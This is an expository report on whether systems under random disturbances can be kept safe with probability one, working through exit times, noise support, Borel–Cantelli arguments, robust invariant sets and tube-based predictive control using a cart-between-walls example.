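# Whether a system under random disturbances can be kept safe with probability one

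## What it means for a system to be safe with probability one

A controlled system is safe with probability one, or almost surely, if it never enters a forbidden state, apart from outcomes whose total probability is zero. The idea comes from control theory and probability theory, and applies to any machine that operates under random disturbances, such as an aircraft in gusty air, a robot with noisy sensors, or a car on a motorway. Often no design can guarantee that such a machine will never fail, so engineers instead state how likely it is to fail over a given length of time.

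### A system that moves in steps

Most of the theory treats time as a sequence of steps. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on control methods that use machine learning, write the general model as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

The state x(t) is everything about the system at step t that affects what happens next. The designer chooses the control action u(t). The disturbance w(t) is a random input that the designer cannot choose or foresee. The law of motion f determines the next state from x(t), u(t) and w(t).

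A car that has to keep to its lane is a simple example. Let x(t) be the distance in metres from the middle of the lane to the middle of the car, negative to the left and positive to the right. (A real car's state also includes its heading and speed, which this example leaves out.) At each step the steering shifts the car by u(t), and the wind and the road shift it by w(t), so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t). In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a centred car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side.

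The safe set contains the states the car may occupy, here every x from −0.8 to 0.8. Leaving it counts as failure, even if the car comes straight back. The exit time is the first step at which the state is outside the safe set, or infinity if the state never leaves. The horizon is the length of time a guarantee covers, which can be finite, such as one journey, or infinite.

A policy is a rule that picks the control action from the observations so far. It may use the whole history, and it may choose actions at random. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove that some policy that uses only the present state and never randomises achieves the maximum probability of staying safe over a finite horizon. Their proof assumes that the policy has access to the exact state and that the model has some continuity.

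Three more terms describe the randomness.

- The support of a random quantity is the range of values it can take: one to six for a die, the whole number line for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. More exactly, a value belongs to the support if every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. A support is bounded if that range is finite in size.
- The hazard is the probability of failing in the next step, given no failure so far. A car with a constant hazard of one in a million per second gets through an hour with probability 99.6 per cent, and through a million seconds (about twelve days) with probability 37 per cent.
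- A Markov decision process is a model in which the present state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. An example is a robot on a chessboard that moves one square in the commanded direction nine times out of ten and otherwise stays put.

### The push comes after the steering

In each step, the policy sets u(t) based on x(t) before the disturbance w(t) occurs. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) describes this order as standard in robust control, which means planning for the worst disturbance within a stated range.

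Because the policy must choose u(t) before it sees w(t), even unlimited steering power can only correct disturbances that have already happened. Suppose the steering could put the car anywhere in a single step. The policy could then choose any aiming point c = x(t) + u(t), but the car would end up at c + w(t). If the wind never shifts the car by more than 0.8 metres, aiming for the middle of the lane keeps it safe forever. If the support of w(t) is wider than the 1.6 metres of room, every aiming point leaves some chance of crossing a line. A policy that could see w(t) first could set u(t) = −x(t) − w(t) and hold the car at zero however strong the wind was.

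Shorter steps reduce this problem because the policy learns of each disturbance sooner. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) explains that in the limit of continuous time, feedback reveals the effect of a disturbance at once and the control can respond arbitrarily fast. Even then, unlimited control force is not enough by itself to guarantee safety. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) gives an example in which the control's inward push grows without limit as the system nears the edge of the safe set, yet the system still has a positive probability of reaching the edge. Safety depends on how fast the push grows relative to the noise.

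### Four guarantees

People who call a system "safe" may mean quite different things. Write τ for the exit time and δ for a small tolerated probability of failure, such as one in a thousand. Four guarantees are in common use:

1. Worst-case safety: the system stays in the safe set for every sequence of disturbances within a stated range. Probabilities play no part.
2. Safety with probability one: P(τ = ∞) = 1.
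3. Safety with probability at least 1 − δ over T steps: P(τ > T) ≥ 1 − δ.
4. Safety with probability at least 1 − δ for ever: P(τ = ∞) ≥ 1 − δ.

Worst-case safety implies safety with probability one, provided the real disturbances stay within the stated range. Safety with probability one implies safety for ever with probability at least 1 − δ, which implies safety over any T steps with at least the same probability. The converse of each implication is false in general. For example, the car with a hazard of one in a million per second is likely to survive an hour, but its probability of surviving t seconds is (1 − 0.000001)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, so its probability of surviving for ever is zero.

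Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, often uses a looser requirement. Schoellig and colleagues describe constrained Markov decision processes, which limit the expected total cost of safety violations. Such a limit can also bound the probability of failure. If every step outside the safe set costs 1 and the expected total is at most 0.01, the probability of ever leaving is at most 0.01. But a low probability of failure does not guarantee a low expected cost. A car that leaves its lane with probability 0.005, but then stays out for a thousand steps, has an expected cost of 5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which works directly with the finite-horizon probability, also notes that the two formulations are not equivalent.

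"Almost surely" also has a narrower meaning in that literature. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a constraint that keeps the accumulated safety cost below a threshold with probability one. If the threshold is above zero, a system can meet this constraint and still make some moves that add to this cost.

### Why probability one is not logical necessity

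In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the probability that the first n tosses all come up heads is 1/2ⁿ. This falls towards zero as n grows, so tails turns up at some point with probability one. The same is true of a biased coin that lands heads 999,999 times in a million, although the expected wait for tails is longer. An endless run of heads is still possible, even though its probability is zero. Every other infinite sequence of tosses also has probability zero, and some sequence has to occur.

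Some philosophers find it hard to accept that a possible event can have probability zero. Williamson (2007) sets out the opposing view, that only impossible events do, in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* One proposal for keeping that view gives an endless run of heads an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Williamson argued that this proposal fails, and *A Better Way of Framing Williamson’s Coin-Tossing Argument* (2022) replies that his argument does not succeed. The dispute does not affect the calculation with ordinary real numbers, which control engineers use.

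The car can be safe with probability one even if some sequences of gusts would push it out of its lane, as long as those sequences together have probability zero. Worst-case safety requires that no such sequence exist. The difference is often smaller than it sounds. Suppose the safe region includes its boundary and the next state varies continuously with the disturbance. If one gust in the support would carry the car out of the region, so would all gusts of nearly the same strength, and together these have positive probability. So if the car stays in the region at the next step with probability one, it does so for every gust in the support.

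### What lasting safety depends on

A set of states is absorbing if the system, once inside, stays inside with probability one. The finished positions of a board game form an absorbing set, since no move leads out of them. For a system with controls, a set is absorbing if at least one choice of actions keeps the system inside with probability one.

Absorbing sets decide a good deal. In a remark on infinite horizons, Laurenti and Lahijanian distinguish two situations. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, the probability of staying safe for ever is the probability of getting to that region without failing first. A car that will reach a secure parking place with probability 0.99 before it crosses a line, and will then stay parked, is safe for ever with probability 0.99. If the safe set contains no such region, the probability is zero, and their example is Gaussian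 noise added to the state at every step. (The proof, for a cart between two walls, comes next.)

No system has a probability of staying safe forever that is strictly between zero and one from every starting state. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, give a short argument for systems without a control input. Let m be the highest probability of staying safe forever from any starting state, and suppose it is above zero. From a state that attains m, this probability is the average of the corresponding probabilities from the possible next states, with a zero for any next state outside the safe set. None of these can exceed m, and their average is m, so every next state also attains m, apart from a set of probability zero. The system therefore moves only between states that attain m, all of which are in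 the safe set, so it stays safe with probability one and m equals one.

Wu and colleagues then close the remaining gap with the reasoning about nearby gusts. Some state has a positive chance of lasting safety if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, meaning one that no disturbance in the support can push the system out of. So a guarantee of 1 − δ for ever, from anywhere, requires a worst-case guarantee from somewhere. It can still cover far more starting states. In one of their nine test systems the largest robust invariant set has a relative volume of 0.10, while the region that they certified as safe for ever with probability at least 0.8 has a relative volume of 0.43. (Their certificates rest on sampled disturbances, so they hold with high confidence and not with certainty.)

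The result has the same form for systems with controls. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) concludes that a process can stay inside a set for ever with positive probability only if the set contains an "attractor", which is an absorbing set in the sense that allows a choice of actions. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) states that the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every state if and only if the safe set contains no absorbing set.

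These theorems require the safe set to be compact, which for ordinary coordinates means finite in extent and including its boundary. They also require the probabilities of the next state to vary continuously with the present one. For example, suppose a machine improves with age, so that its chance of failing is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the next, then 1/16 and so on. Every state carries some risk, so there is no absorbing set among the working states. Yet the product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… is exactly one half, so the machine has an even chance of never failing. The theorems don't apply because the machine's age, which is part of its state, grows without limit, so the safe set isn't compact. Noise that dies away quickly enough can create the same exception.

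A tiny change to the model can also destroy lasting safety. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, start with a system that can stay safe forever with probability one. At each step, with some tiny probability, they replace the model's next state with a random draw that may land outside the safe set. The probability of staying safe forever drops from one to zero, however small the change. The same change would barely affect the probability of staying safe over a short horizon. Anyone who claims that a real machine will stay safe forever with probability one is therefore making the strong claim that the model omits no recurring risk of this kind, even a one-in-a-trillion risk.

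### The question and the ten cases

Whether a system can stay safe for ever, either with probability one or with probability at least 1 − δ, depends on features of the noise, the safe set and the controls. Bounded noise is the favourable case. According to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), most work on robustly safe controllers assumes disturbances with known bounds, although potentially unbounded ones arise naturally from standard tools such as the Kalman filter, which estimates a state from noisy measurements. Work that allows Gaussian noise tends to give up the infinite horizon. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) presents the probability of exit over a finite horizon as a promising alternative for such noise.

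This report examines the question through ten cases. The first compares a cart between two walls under Gaussian noise and under bounded noise, to isolate the effect of the noise's support, the set of values it can take. The cases on wind gusts, ocean waves and satellite navigation errors examine whether real disturbances have a maximum and how very large but rare errors affect a safety margin. A theorem about continuous time that turned out to be false shows how strongly a control must push near the edge of the safe set. Grid worlds and finite games are small enough for a computer to determine exactly whether safety with probability one is possible. For learned controllers, the probability of failure is bounded using supermartingales, quantities whose expected next value never exceeds the present one. Civil aviation works with a permitted failure rate per flight hour. Automated vehicles that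 stop when in trouble need a safe state to stop in, and language models that sample their words may give every output, including a harmful one, positive probability.

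## A cart between two walls under Gaussian noise: why failure becomes certain

A cart stands on a straight track with a wall at each end. Its position x is 0 in the middle of the track, −1 at the left wall and 1 at the right, so the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. Ten times a second a controller reads the position and shifts the cart by u(t), and then a random disturbance shifts it by w(t):

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

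The disturbances w(t) are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The controller measures the position exactly and can move the cart any distance in one step. Its only limitation is that it must choose u(t) before w(t) occurs. The cart fails if it is beyond a wall at the end of a step.

### The best policy and how long it lasts

As with the car in its lane, the controller in effect chooses an aiming point c = x(t) + u(t). If it aims for the middle, the cart fails only when the disturbance exceeds five standard deviations in either direction, which has probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 1.7 million. Every other aiming point is worse, because moving c toward one wall adds more risk there than it removes at the other. For instance, aiming at 0.2 leaves four standard deviations of room on the right and makes failure 55 times as likely.

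The controller can aim for the middle from anywhere on the track, so it never has to accept a higher risk now to reach a better position later. The policy u(t) = −x(t) therefore gives the highest probability of survival over every horizon, which is (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)ᵀ for T steps.

An hour contains 36,000 steps, so the cart has about a 2 per cent chance of hitting a wall within an hour. The mean time to failure is about 48 hours, and half of such carts would fail within 34 hours. Because the hazard is constant, a cart that has survived two days will last about another 48 hours on average, the same as a new one. The chance of lasting a year is about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹.

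These figures depend very strongly on the strength of the noise:

| Standard deviation of w | Failure probability per step | Mean time to failure | Probability of surviving a year | Probability of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 minutes | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 48 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 121 years | 0.992 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ years | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |

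Halving the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the mean time to failure from two days to about 15,000 times the age of the universe. Correcting more often also helps. If each disturbance is the sum of many small independent pushes, a controller that acts twenty times a second faces half the variance per step, and the mean time to failure rises to about 1,000 years. These are enormous gains for an engineer, provided that the Gaussian formula still describes the real disturbance so far from its mean, but the probability of eventual failure, shown in the last column, is still one.

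### Why no policy escapes

The zeros in that column follow from an argument that applies to many systems besides this cart. Suppose the next step always causes failure with probability at least p, regardless of the history and the action chosen. Then, under any policy, the probability of avoiding failure for T steps is at most (1 − p)ᵀ.

The proof goes one step at a time. Take any history in which the system has survived T steps. Whatever action the policy now picks cannot depend on the coming disturbance, so the system survives the next step with probability at most 1 − p. Averaging over all the histories of survival gives

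P(τ > T + 1) ≤ (1 − p) · P(τ > T),

where τ is the exit time. Repeating this from T = 0 gives P(τ > T) ≤ (1 − p)ᵀ. For any fixed p above zero, the right-hand side tends to zero as T grows, so P(τ = ∞) = 0. A policy with a long memory does no better than one without, because each new disturbance is independent of everything it could remember.

For the cart, p is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the same p holds for any machine with x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t) and the same walls and noise. The function f only determines where the next position's distribution is centered, and no interval of length 2 contains more than 1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of this Gaussian's probability. Better sensors and software can therefore reduce the failure probability per step to p, but not below it. The disturbances do not have to be independent, as long as the failure probability of the next step is at least p whatever happened before.

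If the disturbance directly changes only the cart's speed, a cart at rest in the middle is certain to survive the next step, because its next position depends only on its present position and speed. The disturbance affects the position one step later. Tkachev and Abate handle this delay by grouping steps into blocks. If the probability of surviving m steps is at most ρ from every safe state, with ρ below one, then the probability of surviving n steps is at most ρ raised to the number of complete m-step blocks in n. For the cart with noisy speed, m is 2, which halves the exponent, but the survival probability still tends to zero as n grows.

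### From some risk everywhere to certain failure

Both bounds need a single positive number, p or 1 − ρ, that holds across the whole safe set. A system can have some risk of failure in every state without any positive lower bound on that risk. For example, the ageing machine in the introduction had a risk that shrank towards zero with age, and it had an even chance of lasting for ever.

Theorem 1 of Tkachev and Abate gives conditions that exclude such cases for a system whose policy is already fixed. The safe set must be compact, and the process must be weakly continuous, which means roughly that two nearly equal states lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. Under these conditions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state unless the safe set contains a non-empty absorbing subset.

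The proof shrinks the safe set step by step. Let A₁ be the set of safe states from which the system stays safe for one step with probability one, A₂ the set from which it stays safe for two steps with probability one, and so on. Each set lies inside the one before. The system stays safe forever with probability one if it starts in a state that belongs to all of these sets, and such states form the largest absorbing subset of the safe set.

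Now suppose there is no absorbing subset, so no state belongs to all the sets. Weak continuity makes each set compact, and the sets in a shrinking sequence of non-empty compact sets always share a point. So one of the sets, say Aₘ, must be empty, which means the system can fail within m steps from every safe state. By continuity and compactness again, some state attains the highest probability of surviving m steps. This probability is below one because Aₘ is empty, and it serves as the ρ in the block bound. For the cart under Gaussian noise, A₁ is already empty.

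The ageing machine fits the theorem once its states are relabelled. A new machine has state 1/2, and its state becomes 1/3, 1/4 and so on as it ages, so all the working states lie in a finite interval. To be compact, this set must also include its limit point 0, which represents a machine of infinite age. The risk of failure tends to zero as the state approaches 0, so by weak continuity a machine at 0 must stay there and never fail. The point 0 is therefore an absorbing subset, and the machine's probability 1/2 of lasting for ever is consistent with the theorem.

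### How a tiny modelling error changes the answer

The introduction described how Tkachev and Abate turn certain survival into certain failure with a tiny change to the model. In symbols, they replace the model's transition probabilities P by

P′ = (1 − δ)P + δν,

where δ is the small probability of a jump to a random state, and ν is the distribution of that state. The two models are almost the same over one step: for any quantity that lies between −1 and 1, its expected value at the next step differs by at most 2δ. But every step now carries a failure probability of at least δ times the probability that ν puts outside the safe set. By the geometric bound, failure is therefore certain.

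Suppose δ = 10⁻¹², half of ν lies outside the safe set, and the system takes ten steps a second. The probability that a jump causes a failure within an hour is then about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the mean wait for such a failure is about 6,000 years.

The conclusion that failure is certain is just as sensitive to small changes in the noise model. If we cut off the tails of the cart's Gaussian at ±1 and spread the missing probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ over the rest of the curve, the disturbance is bounded, and a cart that always aims for the middle never leaves the track. An hour of measurements would rarely distinguish the two distributions, because the original Gaussian would produce a disturbance beyond ±1 in only about one such hour in fifty.

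This makes it hard to establish lasting safety from data. Tkachev and Abate remark that a negligible change to transition probabilities fitted to measurements can remove every absorbing subset of a compact safe set. Approximate probabilities with a known error can prove that no absorbing subset exists, but not that one does. For the cart, even proving that none exists would require one-step probabilities accurate to better than 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. A claim of lasting safety therefore has to rest on knowledge of the mechanism, such as a physical reason why the disturbance cannot exceed some size.

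### Noise that fades near a rest point

Gaussian noise does not always make failure certain. The geometric bound requires the hazard to stay above some fixed p > 0, but if the noise fades over time, the hazard can fall below any such p.

Suppose the disturbance is proportional to the cart's distance from the middle. Engineers call this multiplicative noise because it multiplies the state. With the policy u(t) = −x(t), the cart moves according to x(t+1) = σ·x(t)·ξ(t), where ξ(t) is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one, and σ sets the strength of the noise. There is no noise in the middle, so the point 0 is an absorbing set.

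Tkachev and Abate analyse the slightly more general system x(t+1) = μ·x(t) + σ·x(t)·ξ(t) by taking logarithms. At each step, log |x| changes by log |μ + σξ|, so it follows a random walk whose long-run behaviour depends on the average change.

- If the average is zero or positive, the cart leaves the safe set with probability one from every starting point except 0.
- If the average is negative, the cart closes in on the middle with probability one (supposing that it could carry on past the walls), and a cart that starts close enough to the middle has a positive chance of never leaving.

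For μ = 0, the average is log σ − 0.635, which is negative when σ is below 1.89. So the cart can have a positive probability of staying safe forever even when the typical disturbance is larger than its distance from the middle.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, look for the best-performing policy that keeps a system safe for ever with probability at least 1 − ε. They use this kind of noise to show that such a policy can exist even when the disturbances are unbounded, contrary to a common assumption in control design. The events "the first violation happens at step 1", "at step 2" and so on exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to the probability of ever failing. This sum must be at most ε.

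To bound the sum, they assume that the expected square of the state shrinks by a constant factor at each step. For the cart with proportional noise, σ = 0.2 and a start at x = 0.5, the expected square of the position after t steps is 0.25 × 0.04ᵗ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that |x(t)| exceeds 1 is at most this value. These bounds sum to about 0.01 over all t ≥ 1, so the cart stays on the track for ever with probability at least about 99 per cent.

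The true probability of reaching a wall is much lower. Tkachev and Abate use a power |x|^q whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a wall is then at most |x(0)|^q. Here q = 66 works, so with |x(0)| = 0.5 the bound is 0.5⁶⁶, or about 10⁻²⁰.

Cordiano and colleagues describe the condition as a first-violation probability that falls to zero fast enough, but fast decay is not enough by itself. The sum of the probabilities over all steps also has to be checked against ε. For the original cart with constant noise, the probability that the first failure happens at step t is p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, which falls exponentially, yet these probabilities add up to one.

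Failure becomes certain again if we add to the proportional noise an independent Gaussian disturbance that never fades, even one with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The probability of failure at each step is then about 3 × 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ even in the middle of the track. No machine will exist long enough for this to matter in practice, but over infinite time a probability this small at every step makes failure certain, just as one in a million would.

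### Noise that fades with time, and the Borel–Cantelli lemma

Noise can also weaken over time. Let p(t) be the probability that the disturbance at step t has magnitude greater than 1. If the disturbances are independent, a cart that always aims for the middle survives forever with probability (1 − p(1))(1 − p(2))(1 − p(3))…. If every p(t) is less than 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … is finite.

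For Gaussian noise, the variance can fall slowly and still make the sum finite. A variance of 1/(4 ln t) at step t is enough, but 1/(2 ln t) falls slightly too slowly. If the cart starts at step 518 of the faster schedule, the standard deviation is 0.2, as before. It is still 0.11 a year later and takes more than two centuries to reach 0.10. The probability that this cart never hits a wall is about 0.9997, whereas the cart with constant noise is certain to fail.

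The Borel–Cantelli lemma is the standard result about such sums. It has two halves:

1. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen.
2. If the events are independent and the sum is infinite, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen.

Let the events be disturbances larger than 1. A single one drives a cart that aims for the middle into a wall. Under constant noise, the probabilities of these events have an infinite sum, so infinitely many occur. Under fading noise, only finitely many occur, but that alone does not guarantee safety, since even one is enough for the cart to fail.

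The inequality behind the finite-sum half is more useful here. The probability that at least one of the events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum over the events after step n tends to zero as n grows, which proves that the events eventually stop. The sum over all steps is an upper bound on the lifetime failure probability.

Under fading Gaussian noise, the cart can stay safe forever with probability at least 1 − δ. It can do so with probability one only if it starts exactly at a rest point where the noise vanishes, because Gaussian noise with any positive variance has some chance of pushing it past a wall in the first step. Whether real noise fades depends on the machine. The error in a position estimate may shrink as measurements accumulate, but wind does not weaken just because a cart has been running for a long time.

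### Why bounded variance is not enough

A common goal in control theory is to keep the second moment of the state, E[x(t)²], below a fixed number at all times, rather than to keep the state inside a set. The original cart meets this goal easily. If it could continue past the walls, its position after each step would equal the latest disturbance, so its second moment would stay at 0.04, but it would still cross a wall with probability one.

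Chatterjee and Lygeros (2013) explain in *Stability and Performance of Stochastic Predictive Control* that a bounded moment limits the probability that the state is far from the origin at time t, with the same limit for every t. This limit applies to each time separately, whereas the exit time depends on the whole trajectory. They add that keeping the state inside a bounded set forever makes no sense as a goal for a linear system with additive, independent Gaussian noise. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) also uses a weaker goal called tightness, which requires that for every small ε there is a distance such that, at each sufficiently late time, the state is within that distance of the origin with probability at least 1 − ε. Like a bounded moment, tightness does not determine the exit time.

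The distinction matters when reading results about weak motors. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Attaining Mean Square Boundedness of a Marginally Stable Stochastic Linear System*, study the cart's equation in any number of dimensions, with a limit r on the size of u(t). Their policy moves the cart towards the middle by r, or all the way if the middle is closer than that. When the cart is further out than r, its expected distance from the middle changes by at most E|w| − r per step, so it drifts inwards on average if r exceeds E|w|, the average size of the disturbance. Together with a bound on the fourth moment of the noise, this drift keeps the second moment of the position bounded. For the cart, a motor that can move it slightly more than 0.16 per step is enough to achieve this.

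Ramponi and colleagues conjectured that the motor could be weaker still. Ganguly and Chatterjee (2022), in *Moment Stability of Stochastic Processes with Applications to Control Systems*, proved that any positive limit on the motor is enough. A motor limited to 0.001 per step would therefore keep the cart's second moment bounded. But a rough calculation puts the cart's average distance from the middle at about 20, and the track ends at 1.

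Those results cover systems that do not diverge on their own. An upright pendulum does, and a simple model of it is x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t) + w(t). If the motor can push by at most 0.2 per step, the motor alone cannot bring the state back once |x| exceeds 2, because the factor of 1.1 then adds more than 0.2 to |x| each step. Unbounded noise can always push the state that far. In *An Impossibility Result Concerning Bounded Average-Moment Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, Cetinkaya and Kishida recount a 2012 theorem by Chatterjee and colleagues that if the noise has unbounded support in an unstable direction, the second moment of the state grows without limit under every policy whose pushes have a fixed maximum.

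Cetinkaya and Kishida then consider motors with no limit on any single push but a limit on their average squared push. For the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with a above 1, they show that the second moment of x diverges if this limit is below (a² − 1) times the variance of the noise. With a = 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 0.0084, which corresponds to a typical push of about 0.09 per step. The result also holds for bounded noise, so a motor that is too weak on average fails even without rare, very large disturbances.

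A diverging second moment rules out safety with probability one, since a cart that stays between the walls has a second moment of at most 1. But the divergence does not make failure certain. With proportional noise and σ = 1.5, the cart's second moment grows by a factor of 2.25 at every step, because increasingly rare runs go very far out. Yet the average change in log |x| is −0.23, so a cart that starts close enough to the middle still has a positive chance of never reaching a wall.

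## The same cart under bounded noise: how a hard guarantee is built

Suppose now that no disturbance can move the cart by more than W in one step. Let the track also slope down from the middle towards both walls, so that a cart left alone ends each step 20 per cent further from the middle, and limit the motor to 0.5 per step:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 0.5 and |w(t)| ≤ W.

The safe set is still |x| ≤ 1. W alone determines whether a controller can keep the cart there forever, whatever the pushes.

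### Three regimes

Take an interval from −r to r and ask whether the controller can hold the cart inside it. The hardest position is the edge, x = r. The slope carries the cart to 1.2r, the motor pulls it back by 0.5, and the worst push adds W. The cart stays inside if 1.2r − 0.5 + W ≤ r, which means

r ≤ (0.5 − W)/0.2.

In addition, r must be at least W, because a push can leave even a cart aimed exactly at the middle anywhere from −W to W. If r meets both conditions, the interval is a robust invariant set.

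| Largest push W | Half-width of the largest interval the controller can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (the whole track) |
| 0.3 | 1 (the whole track) |
| 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.416 | 0.42 |
| 0.42 | none |

Up to W = 0.3, the controller can hold the whole track. Beyond that, it can hold only an inner interval of half-width (0.5 − W)/0.2. Once W exceeds 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417, no r satisfies both conditions. The interval then disappears abruptly instead of shrinking to a point, since its half-width is still about 0.417 at that threshold.

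A cart that starts outside the inner interval may still stay on the track. If W = 0.4 and the cart starts at x = 0.6, nine full-strength pushes to the right would drive it off the track, whatever the controller does, because each push multiplies its distance beyond 0.5 by at least 1.2. But if the pushes are spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, full braking brings the cart back inside the inner interval at the next step with probability 0.85, and from there it can be kept safe forever.

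Above 0.417, failure is certain if strong pushes keep recurring in both directions. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, a push beyond 0.45 has probability at least p in each direction. Wherever the controller aims the cart, one such push away from the middle leaves it at least 0.45 from the middle. Eight more in the same direction take it past the wall. Every block of nine steps therefore has a failure probability of at least p⁹, so eventual failure is certain by the block bound from the previous section. For pushes spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, p⁹ is about 2 × 10⁻¹², a very crude lower bound but still above zero.

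It matters that the pushes can come from both directions. If they are always to the right and range from 0 to 0.5, the controller can keep the cart between −1 and 0 forever by pushing left to counter them.

The threshold of 0.417 agrees with a general theorem by Trodden and colleagues. Under that theorem, no policy for an unstable linear system can withstand disturbances larger than the strength of the control divided by the factor by which the system diverges. The width of the safe set does not appear in this formula, so moving the cart's walls out to ±10 would not help. Width does matter for a system that settles by itself. If the track sloped towards the middle, with a factor of 0.8 instead of 1.2, the threshold would be 0.7 with walls at ±1 and 0.9 with walls at ±2.

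So bounded noise allows a hard guarantee only if the bound is small relative to the motor and the slope. Even with unbounded noise, the cart can have a chance of staying on the track for ever, as it did with proportional noise in the previous section.

### Computing the set backwards

With one coordinate, a little algebra finds the largest robust invariant set. With more, engineers use an iteration that Bertsekas introduced in 1972. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, write it as

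R₀ = X, Rᵢ₊₁ = pre(Rᵢ) ∩ X,

where X is the safe set and pre(R) contains the states from which some allowed control puts the next state in R for every disturbance within the bound. Like the shrinking sets Aᵢ in the previous section, Rᵢ contains the states that can be kept safe for i steps, but here the controller may choose its actions.

For the cart with W = 0.4, each round changes the half-width from r to (r + 0.1)/1.2, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.917, 0.847, 0.789 and so on towards 0.5. With W = 0.45, the half-width falls to 0.424 after eight rounds, which is too narrow for the pushes, so the ninth set is empty. An empty set proves that no policy works. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) explains that from any state outside the k-th set, some disturbances can force the system into the unsafe region within k steps.

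If two successive sets are equal, the iteration has found the largest robust invariant set and can stop. For the cart, it stops immediately when W is 0.3 or less. When W is 0.4, it never stops, because the gap between the set's half-width and 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 1.2 each time but never reaches zero. Rungger and Tabuada point out that not stopping is awkward because the intermediate sets are generally not invariant. A controller built from the third set, with half-width 0.789, is guaranteed to keep the cart safe for only three steps.

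One way around this is to run the iteration with slightly larger disturbances than the real ones. Once two successive sets differ by no more than the extra amount, the newer one is invariant for the real disturbances. With an extra 0.01, the cart's iteration stops after 14 rounds at a half-width of 0.493, a loss of about 1.4 per cent. Another way is to start from a small invariant set and grow it, so that every intermediate set is usable. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) proves, under a mild condition, that these sets approach the largest invariant set exponentially fast.

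The sets become harder to compute in higher dimensions, and Rungger and Tabuada note that in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Errors in the model can also shrink the region the controller can hold. If the cart's slope factor is known only to lie between 1.15 and 1.25, then with W = 0.3 the controller can no longer hold the whole track, only a half-width of 0.8. According to *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026), researchers have mostly treated uncertain factors and outside disturbances separately, and have given the combination comparatively little systematic attention.

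### Tube-based predictive control

An invariant set is a region where the system can stay, but most machines also have to perform a task. Model predictive control plans a sequence of actions several steps ahead, carries out the first one, and plans again from the new state. The tube-based version plans a path for an imaginary system without disturbances and keeps the real system within a fixed distance of that path.

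For the cart, let s(t) be the planned position and v(t) the planned motor command. The controller applies u(t) = v(t) − 1.2(x(t) − s(t)). The correction cancels the deviation left by the previous push, so the new deviation equals the latest push and never exceeds W in magnitude. The real cart therefore stays inside a tube of half-width W around the plan. The plan must satisfy |s| ≤ 1 − W to keep the tube on the track, and |v| ≤ 0.5 − 1.2W to leave the motor enough force for corrections.

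*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005) lets the optimiser start the planned path away from the real state. Tube control then works from every position in the cart's largest invariant set, but a badly chosen correction weakens this result. If the controller corrects by 0.7 times the deviation, deviations can build up to 2W and corrections to 1.4W, and the method fails for W above 0.357.

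*Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (Wang and Angeli, 2026) describes two uses for invariant sets in this scheme. One set confines the deviation from the plan. Another is the region where each plan must end, which ensures that a new plan will exist at the next step.

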